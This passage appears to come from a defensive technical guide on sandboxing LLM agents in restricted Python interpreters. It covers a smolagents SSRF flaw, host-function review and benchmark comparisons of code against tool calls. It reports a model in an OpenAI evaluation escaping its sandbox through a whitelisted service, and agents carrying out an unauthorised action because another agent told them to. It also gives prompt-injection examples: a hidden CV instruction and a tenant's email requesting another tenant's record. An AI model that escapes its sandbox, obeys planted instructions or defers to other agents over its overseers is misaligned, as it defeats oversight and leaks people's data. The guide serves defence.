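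People disagree about whether the library or the developer who approves `requests` is at fault. Choco094late (2026), whose report *Hugging Face smolagents 1.24.0 Server-Side Request Forgery* led to the entry, blames the library because it doesn't limit where an approved module can connect. The security company Miggo also calls the problem a weakness in the sandbox's design, although it cannot point to one faulty line of code.

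The developer is arguably at fault, because smolagents doesn't allow `requests` by default and the purpose of `requests` is to fetch URLs. Nearly seven months earlier, Williams (2025) had warned in *Autonomous AI Agents*, NCC Group's article on smolagents, that adding `requests` creates significant risk, and thought this should be obvious.

Hugging Face's own documentation could have left developers with opposite ideas of what the local interpreter protected them from. One tutorial approves `requests` in an example, although the code there runs in a remote sandbox. The reference page that came with version 1.25.0, three months after the CVE entry, called the interpreter suitable for untrusted code. But in *smolagents 1.25.0*, the introduction to the same version, Roucher (2026) warned that it "must not be used as a security boundary".

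The developer makes the choice that opens the network, but Hugging Face encouraged some developers to expect protection that the interpreter couldn't provide. A filter inside the interpreter would be a poor fix because the interpreter doesn't control what approved modules do. The operating system or the network has to impose the limit instead. The remote executors that Hugging Face now recommends help only if they cannot connect to internal services. A Docker container on the same machine can often connect to those services unless the developer blocks it.

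Databases also differ on which versions are affected and how serious the flaw is. GitLab's *CVE-2026-2654* (2026) lists versions up to 1.24.0, while Snyk lists every version, including 1.26.0. Neither lists a fix. The severity is 6.3 out of 10 in the CVE Program's *huggingface smolagents LocalPythonExecutor requests.post server-side request forgery* (2026), but Aqua Security's *CVE-2026-2654* (2026) shows a later NVD score of 9.8. The lower score assumes that an attacker needs some existing access and can do limited damage, and the higher score assumes neither. Either score could be right for a particular installation, since the damage depends on what the machine can connect to. A home laptop might connect to a printer, but a cloud server might connect to a service that hands out credentials for the company's account.

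### Services on a whitelist

OpenAI (2026) disclosed that in July 2026 a model in a security evaluation reached the internet through a service on its sandbox's whitelist.

A whitelisted service can be a confused deputy too. It has its own permissions, network connections and flaws, and code that takes control of it gains whatever access it has. A developer who asks only what data could leave through the service will miss this. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) recommends four precautions, which it explains for a service that supplies software packages:

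- Block the parts of the service that the agent doesn't need, such as its administration pages.
- Let the service connect only to the package registries it serves.
- Watch for unusual activity, such as large uploads or connections that stay open.
- Protect the service as carefully as one that anyone on the internet can contact.

OpenAI has since added another layer of controls, meant to ensure that one compromised service doesn't by itself give access to the internet or to other internal networks (*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, OpenAI, 2026).

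A service can also pass on data without an attacker taking control of the service. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the security company AIR found such a flaw in Vercel Sandbox, a product for running code in isolation. Code in the sandbox could make an approved server send private data to an attacker's server, while the sandbox itself connected only to the approved server. AIR found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, but a log of the sandbox's own connections would have shown only the approved server.

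The same reasoning applies to host functions. If `add_note(text)` sends its text to an office service that emails every new note to a mailing list, then `add_note` is a function for sending email, despite its name.

### Replies from sub-models

A sub-model call can be risky to approve, even though the sub-model has no tools and can only return text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy" because it has no built-in way to separate instructions from data. Anyone who wrote text that the sub-model reads can therefore influence its reply, and the agent's code may then use that reply in a call that the writer could not have made directly.

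The Record gives the example of a CV containing hidden text that tells a model to approve the candidate for an interview. An agent that screens applicants might run this:

```python
question = "Does this CV meet the requirements? Reply YES or NO."
for name in applicant_names().split():
    if ask_model(question, read_cv(name)) == "YES":
        invite(name)
```

The code acts on the model's reply before any person or other model reads it, so an applicant whose hidden text successfully steers that reply has in effect called `invite`.

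With longer replies, one CV might affect other applicants too, because the sub-model could pass on a hidden instruction to reject everyone from a certain university.

OpenAI's account of the July incident suggests that models accept instructions from one another. OpenAI found that agents did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed to them. One agent had doubts about an unauthorised action but went ahead after another agent told it to. This is indirect evidence about sub-model calls, because those agents had tools and were exchanging messages on their own initiative.

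The host should trust a sub-model's reply no more than the passage it is based on. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, the NCSC advises developers to reduce the impact of an attack instead of hoping for a complete fix, and to reconsider using a language model if the remaining risk is too high. The recruiting agent could draw up a shortlist and leave a person to send the invitations.

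### Files that another program runs later

Code that cannot start a program may still be able to write one that someone else later runs. The `run_tests()` function had this problem because the agent could edit the test files.

An attacker who influenced the prompt might also get an agent to overwrite its own source code. Williams approved `pandas`, `numpy` and `json` in a smolagents agent, copying the import list from a Hugging Face course that more than 100,000 people had joined. In tests, the agent could then read and write program files on the disk, though not every time. If it overwrote its own code, the interpreter would not have executed any forbidden operation, but the new code would run with the host's permissions the next time somebody started the agent.

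Files that don't look like programs can cause similar trouble. A spreadsheet application may evaluate formulas in a table the agent exported. Pickle files carry the risk described earlier. The remote executors in smolagents now exchange data as JSON by default, and Hugging Face warns developers to allow pickle only if they fully trust the environment where the code runs.

If an agent only has to produce a report, the host can offer `save_report(text)` and choose the folder and file name itself. No program should load code or settings from that folder. Software that the agent writes needs its own sandbox, as the tests did.

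### Two harmless functions that leak together

A letting agency manages 40 flats and uses an agent to answer tenants' emails. The developer approves two functions:

```python
tenant_record(flat: str) -> str              # name, phone number, unpaid rent
send_message(flat: str, text: str) -> None   # goes to that flat's tenant
```

`tenant_record` and `send_message` each seem reasonable on their own. `tenant_record` can only return text to a REPL that has no network access. Without `tenant_record`, `send_message` has no private information to send, and it can contact only the agency's tenants.

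The tenant of flat 12 then emails about a broken boiler and adds a hidden instruction to include the record for flat 7 in the reply. If the model obeys, it needs only one line:

```python
send_message("12", tenant_record("7"))
```

Both flats exist and the message is short, so the call passes every check on its arguments. The code also meets the reachability condition, because it has used only strings and approved functions. With 40 records and 40 recipients, the two functions can be combined in 1,600 ways, and 1,560 of these send a tenant somebody else's record.

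More generally, let *S*(*f*) be the private information that a function *f* can return, and let *A*(*f*) be the people outside who can learn something from the arguments that code passes to *f*. For a REPL with functions *f*₁ to *f*ₙ, define

*S* = *S*(*f*₁) ∪ … ∪ *S*(*f*ₙ) and *A* = *A*(*f*₁) ∪ … ∪ *A*(*f*ₙ).

Unless something else restricts the flow of data, a reviewer should assume that anything in *S* can reach anyone in *A*. Adding one function can therefore expose information from all the others. Even `exchange_rate` adds the exchange-rate service to *A*, although each call can leak very little.

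The agency can avoid the leak by starting a new session for each email and having the host set which flat the session is for. The functions become `my_record()` and `reply(text)`, and in a session for flat 12 both apply only to flat 12. *S* then contains one record and *A* contains the tenant it describes. This works only if the host discards the REPL's variables between sessions, because a record left over from flat 7 could be sent to flat 12. For jobs that need several tenants' records at once, the host could keep the records in a wrapper like TACIT's, or require a person to approve each message.

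The effects of repeated calls to a single function can also add up. If `refund(order)` can pay back at most 20 euros per call, a loop over 1,000 orders can pay back 20,000 euros.

### Reviewing a new function

The NCSC's advice, as SecurityBrief UK reports it, includes controlling which internal systems an AI component can access and which actions it can trigger. In a restricted REPL, host functions determine both, so a developer should review each one before adding it. Suppose the letting agency wants to add `book_repair(trade, details)`, which sends a job to a contractor. A review could go through these points:

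1. Authority: list everything the function could do with the permissions it has, whatever its description says. If `book_repair` uses a database login that can change any table, replace the login with one that can only add repair jobs.
2. Destinations: fix every address, file and recipient that the code doesn't need to choose. The host takes the flat from the session and looks up the contractor itself. The reviewer also finds out where the contractor's booking system sends the job next.
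3. Arguments: check the exact type of each argument, and accept a choice from a list instead of free text where possible. `trade` can be one of six words, which carry less than three bits of information. `details` has to be free text, so the host limits it to 500 characters, but that is still enough to hold a tenant's whole record.
4. Result: return only what the agent needs, and limit its length. Here that is a date or a short reason for refusal. The host removes internal addresses and keys from error messages, and treats anything the contractor wrote as untrusted.
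5. Combinations: add the function to *S* and *A*, then write the most harmful snippet that the complete set of functions allows. The contractor is now in *A* and could receive everything that `my_record()` returns. A contractor may need the tenant's phone number but has no need to know about unpaid rent, so the developer removes the rent from records in these sessions.
6. Totals: limit calls and spending for each session and each day. A limit per call doesn't stop a loop, and a limit per session doesn't stop someone who sends 100 emails.
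7. Logging: record the session, the arguments, the size of the result and whether the call succeeded. Keep the log where the agent's code cannot change it, and leave out passwords and keys. An alert for unusual patterns, such as a long run of failed calls, makes it more likely that somebody will notice an attack in progress.
8. Human approval: require it when a mistake would be expensive or hard to undo, for instance when a repair costs more than 200 euros. The host shows the person the actual contractor, details and price, not the model's summary, and then carries out exactly that call. Asking about every small repair would probably make people less careful, as it did with Claude Code's users.

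The developer should repeat the review whenever the function's permissions, the service behind it, or the other functions in the REPL change. Hardy points out that the compiler's code for writing output was correct when written. The same code became unsafe when Tymshare gave the compiler permission to write in its own folder.

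## What restriction costs the agent

When a function fails the review, the agent has to do without it. How much that matters depends on the job. Pydantic describes the options as a range. At one end, a model picks a function and fills in some JSON, and at the other it controls the user's mouse and keyboard. A developer choosing a REPL is mostly concerned with four points on that range:

| What the agent gets | A task it can do | A task it cannot do |
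|---|---|---|
| Single tool calls | Look up one tenant's unpaid rent | Find duplicates among 50,000 payments, since every result has to pass through the model |
| A text-only REPL | Search a 600,000-character contract and question a sub-model about each match | Read the scanned pages at the back of the contract |
| A Python subset, such as Monty | Add up expenses for each employee from JSON records | Train a classifier with scikit-learn, a machine-learning library |
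| Full Python in a container | Train that classifier, or install a package and run its tests | Change a setting in a program that exists only on the user's desktop |

A host function can relax these limits. If the host provides one that extracts text from scanned pages, the text-only REPL can handle the whole contract. But the developer has to foresee the need, whereas an agent with full Python can often install missing tools itself.

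### What code adds to tool calls

Wang and colleagues made an early case for code in 2024 with CodeAct, an agent that acts by running Python instead of filling in JSON. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) reports that CodeAct achieved up to 20% higher success with 30% fewer turns on tasks that needed several tools.

Patel and colleagues repeated the comparison with 14 models released between November 2024 and July 2026, using 309 tasks from the function-calling benchmark BFCL v4. Code matched or beat tool calls for 11 models, and two versions of GPT-5.6 gained the most, at 10.6 percentage points. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini scored 20 to 27 points lower with code because they wrote the characters `\n` where a script needed a real line break, which caused a Python syntax error. The same mistake partly explains why code scored 14.1 points lower on average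 in the benchmark categories that require several independent calls.

Code had a clear advantage on very long lists of calls. Claude Sonnet 5 began to drop ordinary tool calls when a task needed more than about 70 in one step, but its scripts handled 100. But the functions in this benchmark only recorded their arguments, so the scores measure whether a model makes the right calls, not what its code can do with the results.

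*Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) tested three models in a simulated company, where they had 42 tools that return data, for things like invoices, calendars and support tickets. A program checked the company's state after each of 119 tasks.

| Model | Success, tool calls | Success, code | Success, code without descriptions of results | Tokens per task, tool calls | Tokens per task, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
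| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 99.2% | 97.5% | 26,602 | 4,362 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6% | 89.1% | 66.4% | 16,779 | 5,112 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 55.5% | 16.0% | 74,608 | 7,553 |

Some of the token savings have little to do with code. With tool calls, the model received descriptions of all 42 tools on every turn, while with code it searched for the ones it needed. (In an example from Anthropic, the descriptions of 58 tools take up about 55,000 tokens before the conversation starts.) When Rai had a small model choose the tools in advance, Qwen still used 62% fewer tokens with code than with tool calls.

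The fourth column gives results after Rai removed the notes on what each tool returns, such as whether the result is a list and which fields it has. Without them, Gemma and Nemotron did worse with code than with tool calls. A model making ordinary calls sees each result before it decides what to do next, but a model writing a script has to know the form of the result in advance. The comments beside the contract agent's functions, such as "positions of a phrase, separated by spaces", supply this information in a few words. The 119 tasks came from only 21 templates, and Gemma's small gain from code could be due to chance.

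The benefit of code also depends on how many steps a task has. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) compares code with tool calls for robots controlled by GPT-6 Astra. Only the code agent solved 96 of the task instances, and only the tool-calling agent solved another 36. In 52 of the 96, the tool-calling agent ran out of model calls. In about a quarter of the remaining 44, the code agent just started a ready-made control model, which succeeded in its run but not in the tool-calling agent's, so luck played some part. On the simplest tasks, the two approaches cost about the same per attempt, $0.96 with code and $0.94 with tool calls.

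Pydantic tested another small task, comparing the weather in London and Paris. With tool calls, Claude Sonnet 4.5 used four model calls, 12.2 seconds and 4,100 input tokens. With one script, it used two model calls, 9.1 seconds and 3,300 input tokens, and the cost fell from $0.019 to $0.017. This is a single example from the company that makes Monty. Pydantic calls the saving modest and expects larger ones on more complex tasks, which fits Rai's results.

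The scripts in Patel and colleagues' and Rai's tests ran in ordinary Python, so the results don't show how well a restricted subset would do. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of one restriction by removing the function that calls a sub-model from their REPL. With GPT-5, the score on questions about 1,000 documents fell from 91.3 to 88.0. On OOLONG, a benchmark that requires judging nearly every line of a long list, it fell from 56.0 to 36.0, below the 44.0 GPT-5 scored by reading the list directly. With another model, Qwen3-Coder, removing the function raised the score on questions about software from 56.0 to 66.0. A developer therefore has to test a function's value with the specific model and tasks.

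### λ-RLM: a REPL in which the model writes no code

Roy, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *The Y-Combinator for LLMs*, took restriction much further. Their system, λ-RLM, keeps the REPL of a recursive language model but doesn't let the model write programs for it. The REPL runs only combinations of eight trusted operations:

| Operation | What it does |
|---|---|
| SPLIT | Cuts a text into a given number of pieces |
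| PEEK | Returns the characters between two positions |
| MAP | Applies a function to every item in a list |
| FILTER | Keeps the items that pass a test |
| REDUCE | Combines a list into one value, two items at a time |
| CONCAT | Joins several texts into one |
| CROSS | Forms every pair from two lists |
| M | Sends a text to the language model and returns the reply |

Each operation has fixed types. SPLIT, for example, takes a text and a whole number and returns a list of texts. A run goes like this:

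1. The host stores the input in the REPL and gives the model its length and first 500 characters.
2. The model chooses one of six task types from a menu, such as searching, summarising or comparing pairs.
3. If the input fits in the model's context window, the model answers directly.
4. Otherwise, an ordinary program called the planner looks up the plan for that task type and calculates how many pieces to make.
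5. The REPL splits the input until each piece is small enough, sends the pieces to the model and combines the replies.

Let *P* be the input, *k* the number of pieces in each split, *τ* the largest piece that the model may receive, and ⊕ the rule for combining results. The whole program *F* is then

*F*(*P*) = *M*(*P*) if |*P*| ≤ *τ*, and otherwise *F*(*P*) = *F*(*P*₁) ⊕ … ⊕ *F*(*P*ₖ).

The name comes from the lambda calculus, a minimal notation for functions. Functions there have no names, so they cannot call themselves by name. The Y-combinator is a standard way to make them recursive.

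To find how often each category occurs in a list, the model counts the categories in each piece of the list and ordinary code adds up the counts. To compare pairs of entries, the model labels each entry once and code forms the pairs. A list of 1,000 entries has almost 500,000 pairs, but the model doesn't have to be called separately for each one.

The model writes no code, so a hidden instruction in the input cannot make it write malicious code. The instruction could still influence the model's choice of task type or its reply about a piece of the input. Roy and colleagues designed the restrictions to make runs reliable and predictable, and they don't test attacks.

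### The guarantees

Roy and colleagues prove that every run ends, provided that the model always replies and the other operations always finish. Each split makes the pieces smaller, so the splitting has to stop. For an input of *n* tokens, the number of levels and the number of model calls are

*d* = ⌈logₖ(*n*/*τ*)⌉ and *N* = *k*ᵈ + 1.

In the worked example, the planner splits an input of 131,000 tokens into five pieces, so the run takes six model calls, one for each piece and one to choose the task type. The planner estimates a cost of $0.17 before the run starts. A shared call budget caps the total number of calls but can stop a run halfway through. The formula is exact only for the basic plan, because some plans discard irrelevant pieces and others call the model again to combine the replies.

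The guarantee about accuracy is weaker. Suppose the model handles each piece correctly with probability *a*, independently of the others, and each level of combining preserves a correct result with probability *c*. The chance that the whole answer is correct is then at least

*a*^(*k*ᵈ) × *c*ᵈ.

If *a* is 95% and combining never fails, the bound is 77% for five pieces but only 28% for 25. Because the number of pieces grows in proportion to the input's length, the bound falls exponentially with length. Roy and colleagues say accuracy falls as a power of length, much more slowly than the exponential fall they assume for a model reading everything at once, but their bound doesn't support this. Accuracy stays constant only in the easier case where each question depends on a single piece.

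The paper also proves that splitting into two pieces minimises its bound on cost, but its worked example uses five, and its detailed algorithm calculates the number with a different formula. The termination proof doesn't depend on the number of pieces.

### Where free code did better

Roy and colleagues compared λ-RLM with an ordinary recursive language model on four tasks. S-NIAH hides one fact in a long text, and OOLONG is the list-judging benchmark described above. OOLONG-Pairs asks about pairs of entries in such a list, and CodeQA asks about large collections of source code. They used nine models with openly available weights, from Mistral-7B to Llama-3.1-405B. These are averages over the nine:

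| Task | Free code | λ-RLM | Gain | Models that did better with free code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-NIAH | 26.6 | 36.8 | 10.1 | 1 of 9 |
| OOLONG | 40.0 | 54.4 | 14.3 | 2 of 9 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 18.7 | 45.7 | 27.0 | 0 of 9 |
| CodeQA | 37.0 | 42.6 | 5.6 | 4 of 9 |

The overall gain is 14.3 points. Roy and colleagues' own summary gives 19.4, which doesn't match the individual scores they report.

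λ-RLM won 29 of the 36 comparisons and was three to four times faster on average. It helped weak models most. Qwen3-8B rose from 13.8 to 35.7 on average, about level with the much larger Llama-3.3-70B writing free code. Llama-3.1-405B rose only from 55.3 to 57.9. Among the three models that Roy and colleagues class as strong, free code won half of the 12 comparisons.

Free code did best on CodeQA, where Llama-3.1-405B scored 62.1 with it and 55.7 with λ-RLM. Roy and colleagues attribute the gap to how strong models worked through the code: they read it in several passes, went back to earlier files and split the text at function boundaries. λ-RLM's fixed plans could not express these strategies. On S-NIAH, the same model did slightly better with free code because it wrote its own search patterns.

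These results support fixed operations for small models and for jobs whose steps the developer knows in advance. They are less informative about the best current models, which write much better code than any of the nine. Training can also remove some of the failures that λ-RLM avoids. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* reports that training Qwen3.8-27B for a REPL with free code improved its results on eight hard benchmarks by an average of 26.9% and roughly halved its token use.

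### Why whitelists grow

Models learn Python from programs that import whatever they need, and they tend to write the same way in a restricted REPL. *NS-Copilot* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that analyses brain recordings in a container with restricted imports. Of 325 runs, 25 failed because of code errors or forbidden imports, and eight of those (about 2.5% of all runs) involved a forbidden import. Each failure used up one attempt, and the agent went on to the next.

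A short whitelist can be enough for a narrow job. The agent in *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* can import only four modules. Its developers say that three of them, which handle JSON, arithmetic and text patterns, are enough for the great majority of drug lookups.

If the REPL refuses a share *r* of snippets, and a retry is as likely to fail as the first attempt, the model writes an average of 1/(1 − *r*) snippets for each one that runs. That is 1.03 when *r* is 2.5%, which is hardly noticeable, and 1.43 when *r* is 30%. The model also has to process the conversation again before each retry.

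An agent can also trigger several refusals in a row. *SCOPE* (2025) describes agents that tried to import a forbidden library, such as pandas, and received an error that often listed the permitted modules. In several cases, the agent ignored the list and tried another forbidden library.

An agent that gets no explanation can waste far more effort. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 coding agents a full shell and then restricted it without telling them. The strictest setting allowed connections only to a fixed list of developer sites, made system folders read-only and removed administrator rights. This made seven of the 89 tasks impossible. Across all 89, success fell by 7.1 to 18.3 points, depending on the agent, and the cost per task rose by 16% to 167%.

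The agents rarely gave up early. In two tasks the researchers examined closely, they almost always built workarounds, for example by compiling tools from source, and the median cost roughly tripled. Runs that hit the network block averaged 10.5 refused connections. These agents had much more access than a restricted REPL gives, but the same persistence could raise costs in a REPL with vague error messages.

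Developers therefore have a reason to approve any library the model's code repeatedly tries to import. Approving pandas stops the import errors immediately, but it also exposes file and network functions, which developers may not notice because they cause no errors.

Some tasks need such libraries. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) asks agents to find formulas that fit data, and permits NumPy, SciPy, scikit-learn, pandas and six small standard modules. The host loads the data into the REPL beforehand and has to block direct reads of the task folder so the agent cannot find the hidden test data.

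People who build restricted interpreters face the same pressure. In an early article about Monty, Pydantic asked users to report Python features that models tried to use, and promised that "if LLMs want it, we'll add it". Pydantic also said Monty would probably never run third-party packages, and planned to offer popular ones through host functions instead.

In one of Pydantic's examples, an agent had to collect prices from web pages too long for the model to read. The host kept the browser and Beautiful Soup, a library for extracting parts of a web page, and gave the agent's code copied text and a numbered handle for each open page. This is safer than putting either library in the REPL, but the function that opens pages accepts any web address, so it carries the same risks as `fetch_page`.

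### What to log

A developer can decide more sensibly what to add by recording a few figures:

- The share of snippets refused, divided by cause: unsupported syntax, a forbidden import, a missing function, a bad argument or a resource limit.
- Retries per task, and how often one refusal directly follows another. Repeated refusals suggest that the error message doesn't tell the model what to do instead.
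- The name of each module or function that the code requested and didn't get.
- Approved functions that no session has used, for example in the past month. These add risk and take up space in the model's instructions, so the developer should remove them or keep them for the few sessions that need them.
- Tokens and time per completed task, including the cost of tasks that failed.

Suppose the letting agency's agent writes 2,000 snippets in a month and the REPL refuses 90 of them, or 4.5%. Sixty tried to import pandas to add up rent payments, 20 called `open`, and 10 were refused for unrelated reasons. Approving pandas would remove two thirds of the refusals, but so would a line in the instructions telling the model to use the `csv` module, or a host function that adds up a column. The 20 calls to `open` are worth investigating. They may just reflect how the model usually writes Python, but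 they could also be the first sign that a tenant's email contains a hidden instruction.

Restrictions can make an agent's answers worse even when the refusal rate is low. A model that knows pandas is unavailable, for example, may give a worse answer without ever trying to import it. To measure this effect, the developer can run the same sample of tasks on invented data in the restricted REPL and in an isolated container with full Python, then compare success and cost.

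Davidovich and colleagues also tested the restrictions without a model, by running the benchmark's published solutions under the strictest rules. On the 50 tasks whose solutions still worked, the agents' success rate barely changed, from 73.8% to 71.8%. On another 32 tasks, where the published solution failed but the researchers found one that worked, the success rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. A developer could similarly write solutions to a few typical tasks by hand and see which fail in the restricted REPL.

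### Does the agent need a full sandbox?

Pydantic tells developers that they probably don't need a complete machine. It argues that a developer who starts with one has to find and close every dangerous route, while a developer who starts with nothing adds only what the job needs. Containers from online services also bring delays, charges and dependence on another company. But Pydantic acknowledges that these services give models enormous capabilities and that their use is growing very quickly.

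The argument is convincing for agents that mainly call a company's own functions and then filter, count or combine the results. DrugClaw did this kind of work with four modules, and TACIT's stricter checks did not reduce performance on simulated customer service. Pydantic gives no figures for how many agents work this way.

Scientific analysis and software development soon need more than a minimal whitelist allows. The brain-recording agent has to prepare data and train classifiers, which would be very laborious without numerical libraries. Fixed functions can still handle a large part of the work. Liu and colleagues run nine specialised models through functions that take a recording and return a list of numbers, so the agent's code never handles the models themselves.

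Many agents need libraries for only some of their work. The letting agency's agent answers emails every day, but the agency might want a statistical forecast of late rent only once a month. Adding the forecasting libraries to the REPL that can send messages would expose tenants to more risk for one monthly task. The host could instead offer a function that sends the model's code and a copy of the payment table, with names removed, to a container with full Python, no network and no credentials. The container would return only text, and the host would discard the container afterwards. The email REPL could keep its short whitelist, and a monthly wait for the container to start would hardly matter.
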